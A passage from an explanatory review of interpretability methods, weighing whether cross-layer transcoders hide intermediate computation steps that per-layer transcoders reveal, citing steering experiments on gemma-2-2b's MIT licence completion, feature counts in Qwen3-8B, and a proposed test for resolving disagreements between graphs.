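Lange and colleagues' most specific example is the MIT software licence, where gemma-2-2b continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The PLT graph has late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering them with a multiplier of −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggested pure memorisation. One of the two steered features is in layer 25, where it can only affect the output directly, so the experiment shows that Gemma can use these features but doesn't show how it activates them. Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT graph could be right about this prompt and that the intermediate structure could be an artefact of the PLTs.

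Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of the pattern in Qwen3-8B. Layer 3 of their CLT had 13.8 active features per token, more than its low reconstruction error would call for, which they consider consistent with Lange and colleagues' argument. But the number peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and a JumpReLU CLT also peaked there, so neither CLT had moved most of its features to the first layers.

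In gemma-2-2b's smaller CLT, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron. They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a feature that correctly combined the work of several layers might not match any single neuron either, so the finding is also compatible with CLTs working as intended.

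Two results covered earlier suggest that the problem is limited. Gemma's larger CLT has features for states and authors, and swapping them often changed the answer, so the CLT hasn't collapsed every two-step question into one step. CLTs and PLTs also predicted the effects of interventions about equally well in Anthropic's 18-layer model.

PLTs are still the safer choice for questions about intermediate steps. Their graphs are longer, and chains like the seven-step one about Copenhagen may only repeat a concept. But a reader can group repeated features afterwards, and cannot recover a step that a CLT never represented. If the two types of graph disagree, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what the later layer reads from the earlier one in the original model. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same concept, but break if the later layer transforms the earlier result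 into something new, in which case the graph needs both steps.
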